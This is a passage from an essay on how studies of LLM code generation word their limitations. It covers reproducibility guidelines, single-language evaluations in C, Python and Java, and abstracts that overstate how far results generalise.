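Some people only need to know about one language. For a company that writes only C, a model's particular skill in C is part of what it wants to measure. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, but ranked the models themselves with a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. A C-only study would suit such a company if its tasks resembled the company's own work, and in this case more C tasks would be worth adding. The industrial partners of Kjellberg's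 team use C for embedded systems, so the short RosettaCode programs are a bigger limitation for them than the single language.

### How papers word their limits

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest current advice on reporting. The group of 22 researchers last revised it in June 2026. It has eight guidelines, which separate requirements from recommendations, and a checklist for authors and reviewers. Among other things, it says researchers should report model versions and settings, describe the prompts and the system around the model, choose suitable baselines, benchmarks and metrics, and state the study's limitations and how they addressed them.

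The guidelines mainly address whether other people can repeat a study. In one check they cite, 18 papers had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the results could be fully reproduced. A repeatable study may still not generalise, since another team could get the same compile rates in C and learn nothing about Rust. But a team that wants to repeat the experiment in Rust, with everything else unchanged, needs the details that make the original repeatable.

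The guidelines also cite a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one problem specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. Papers that do discuss their limits handle them in very different ways.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, trained small models to write a function by looking at the code that calls it. On one of their benchmarks, this training raised the pass@1 of a model with half a billion parameters from 12.13% to 22.81%. They tested only Python, and write, "We therefore restrict our empirical claims to Python". They explain that results might differ in other languages because their tool finds calls by examining code without running it, which is easier in some languages than in others. They expect the general idea to work in any language,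 but present this as a question for future work. The one weakness is that the abstract never mentions the restriction to Python.

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, make a much broader claim from similar evidence. Their method searches for the smallest rewording of a task that makes a model's program go wrong, and they tested it on four models, in Java only. They accept that the models' scores may not transfer to other languages, but they are confident that their conclusions about the method's effectiveness and efficiency are "generalisable to all programming languages and all scenarios".

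The mathematical results about the search don't depend on the language. The efficiency claim is harder to defend for other languages, because the method checks each program with tests from EvoSuite, a Java tool. Generating those tests took about 320 of the roughly 350 seconds needed to test each rewording. Another language would need a different tool, which might be slower or produce weaker tests.

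The same three researchers were more careful in an earlier Java study. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) compared programs by four models with human solutions. The models' programs had 63% more "code smells", signs that a program will be hard to maintain. They note that few of the 1,000 tasks needed more than one class, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task that the dataset represents well. The abstract mentions Java when it describes the experiments, but its concluding sentence calls code written by language models noticeably poorer than human code without mentioning Java or small tasks.

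Most readers see the abstract, so it should state the study's limits in the same sentence as the result. The RosettaCode study's abstract could say: "On 699 short C tasks, showing 16 models their compiler errors and allowing up to five attempts raised their compilation rates by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points over a single attempt."
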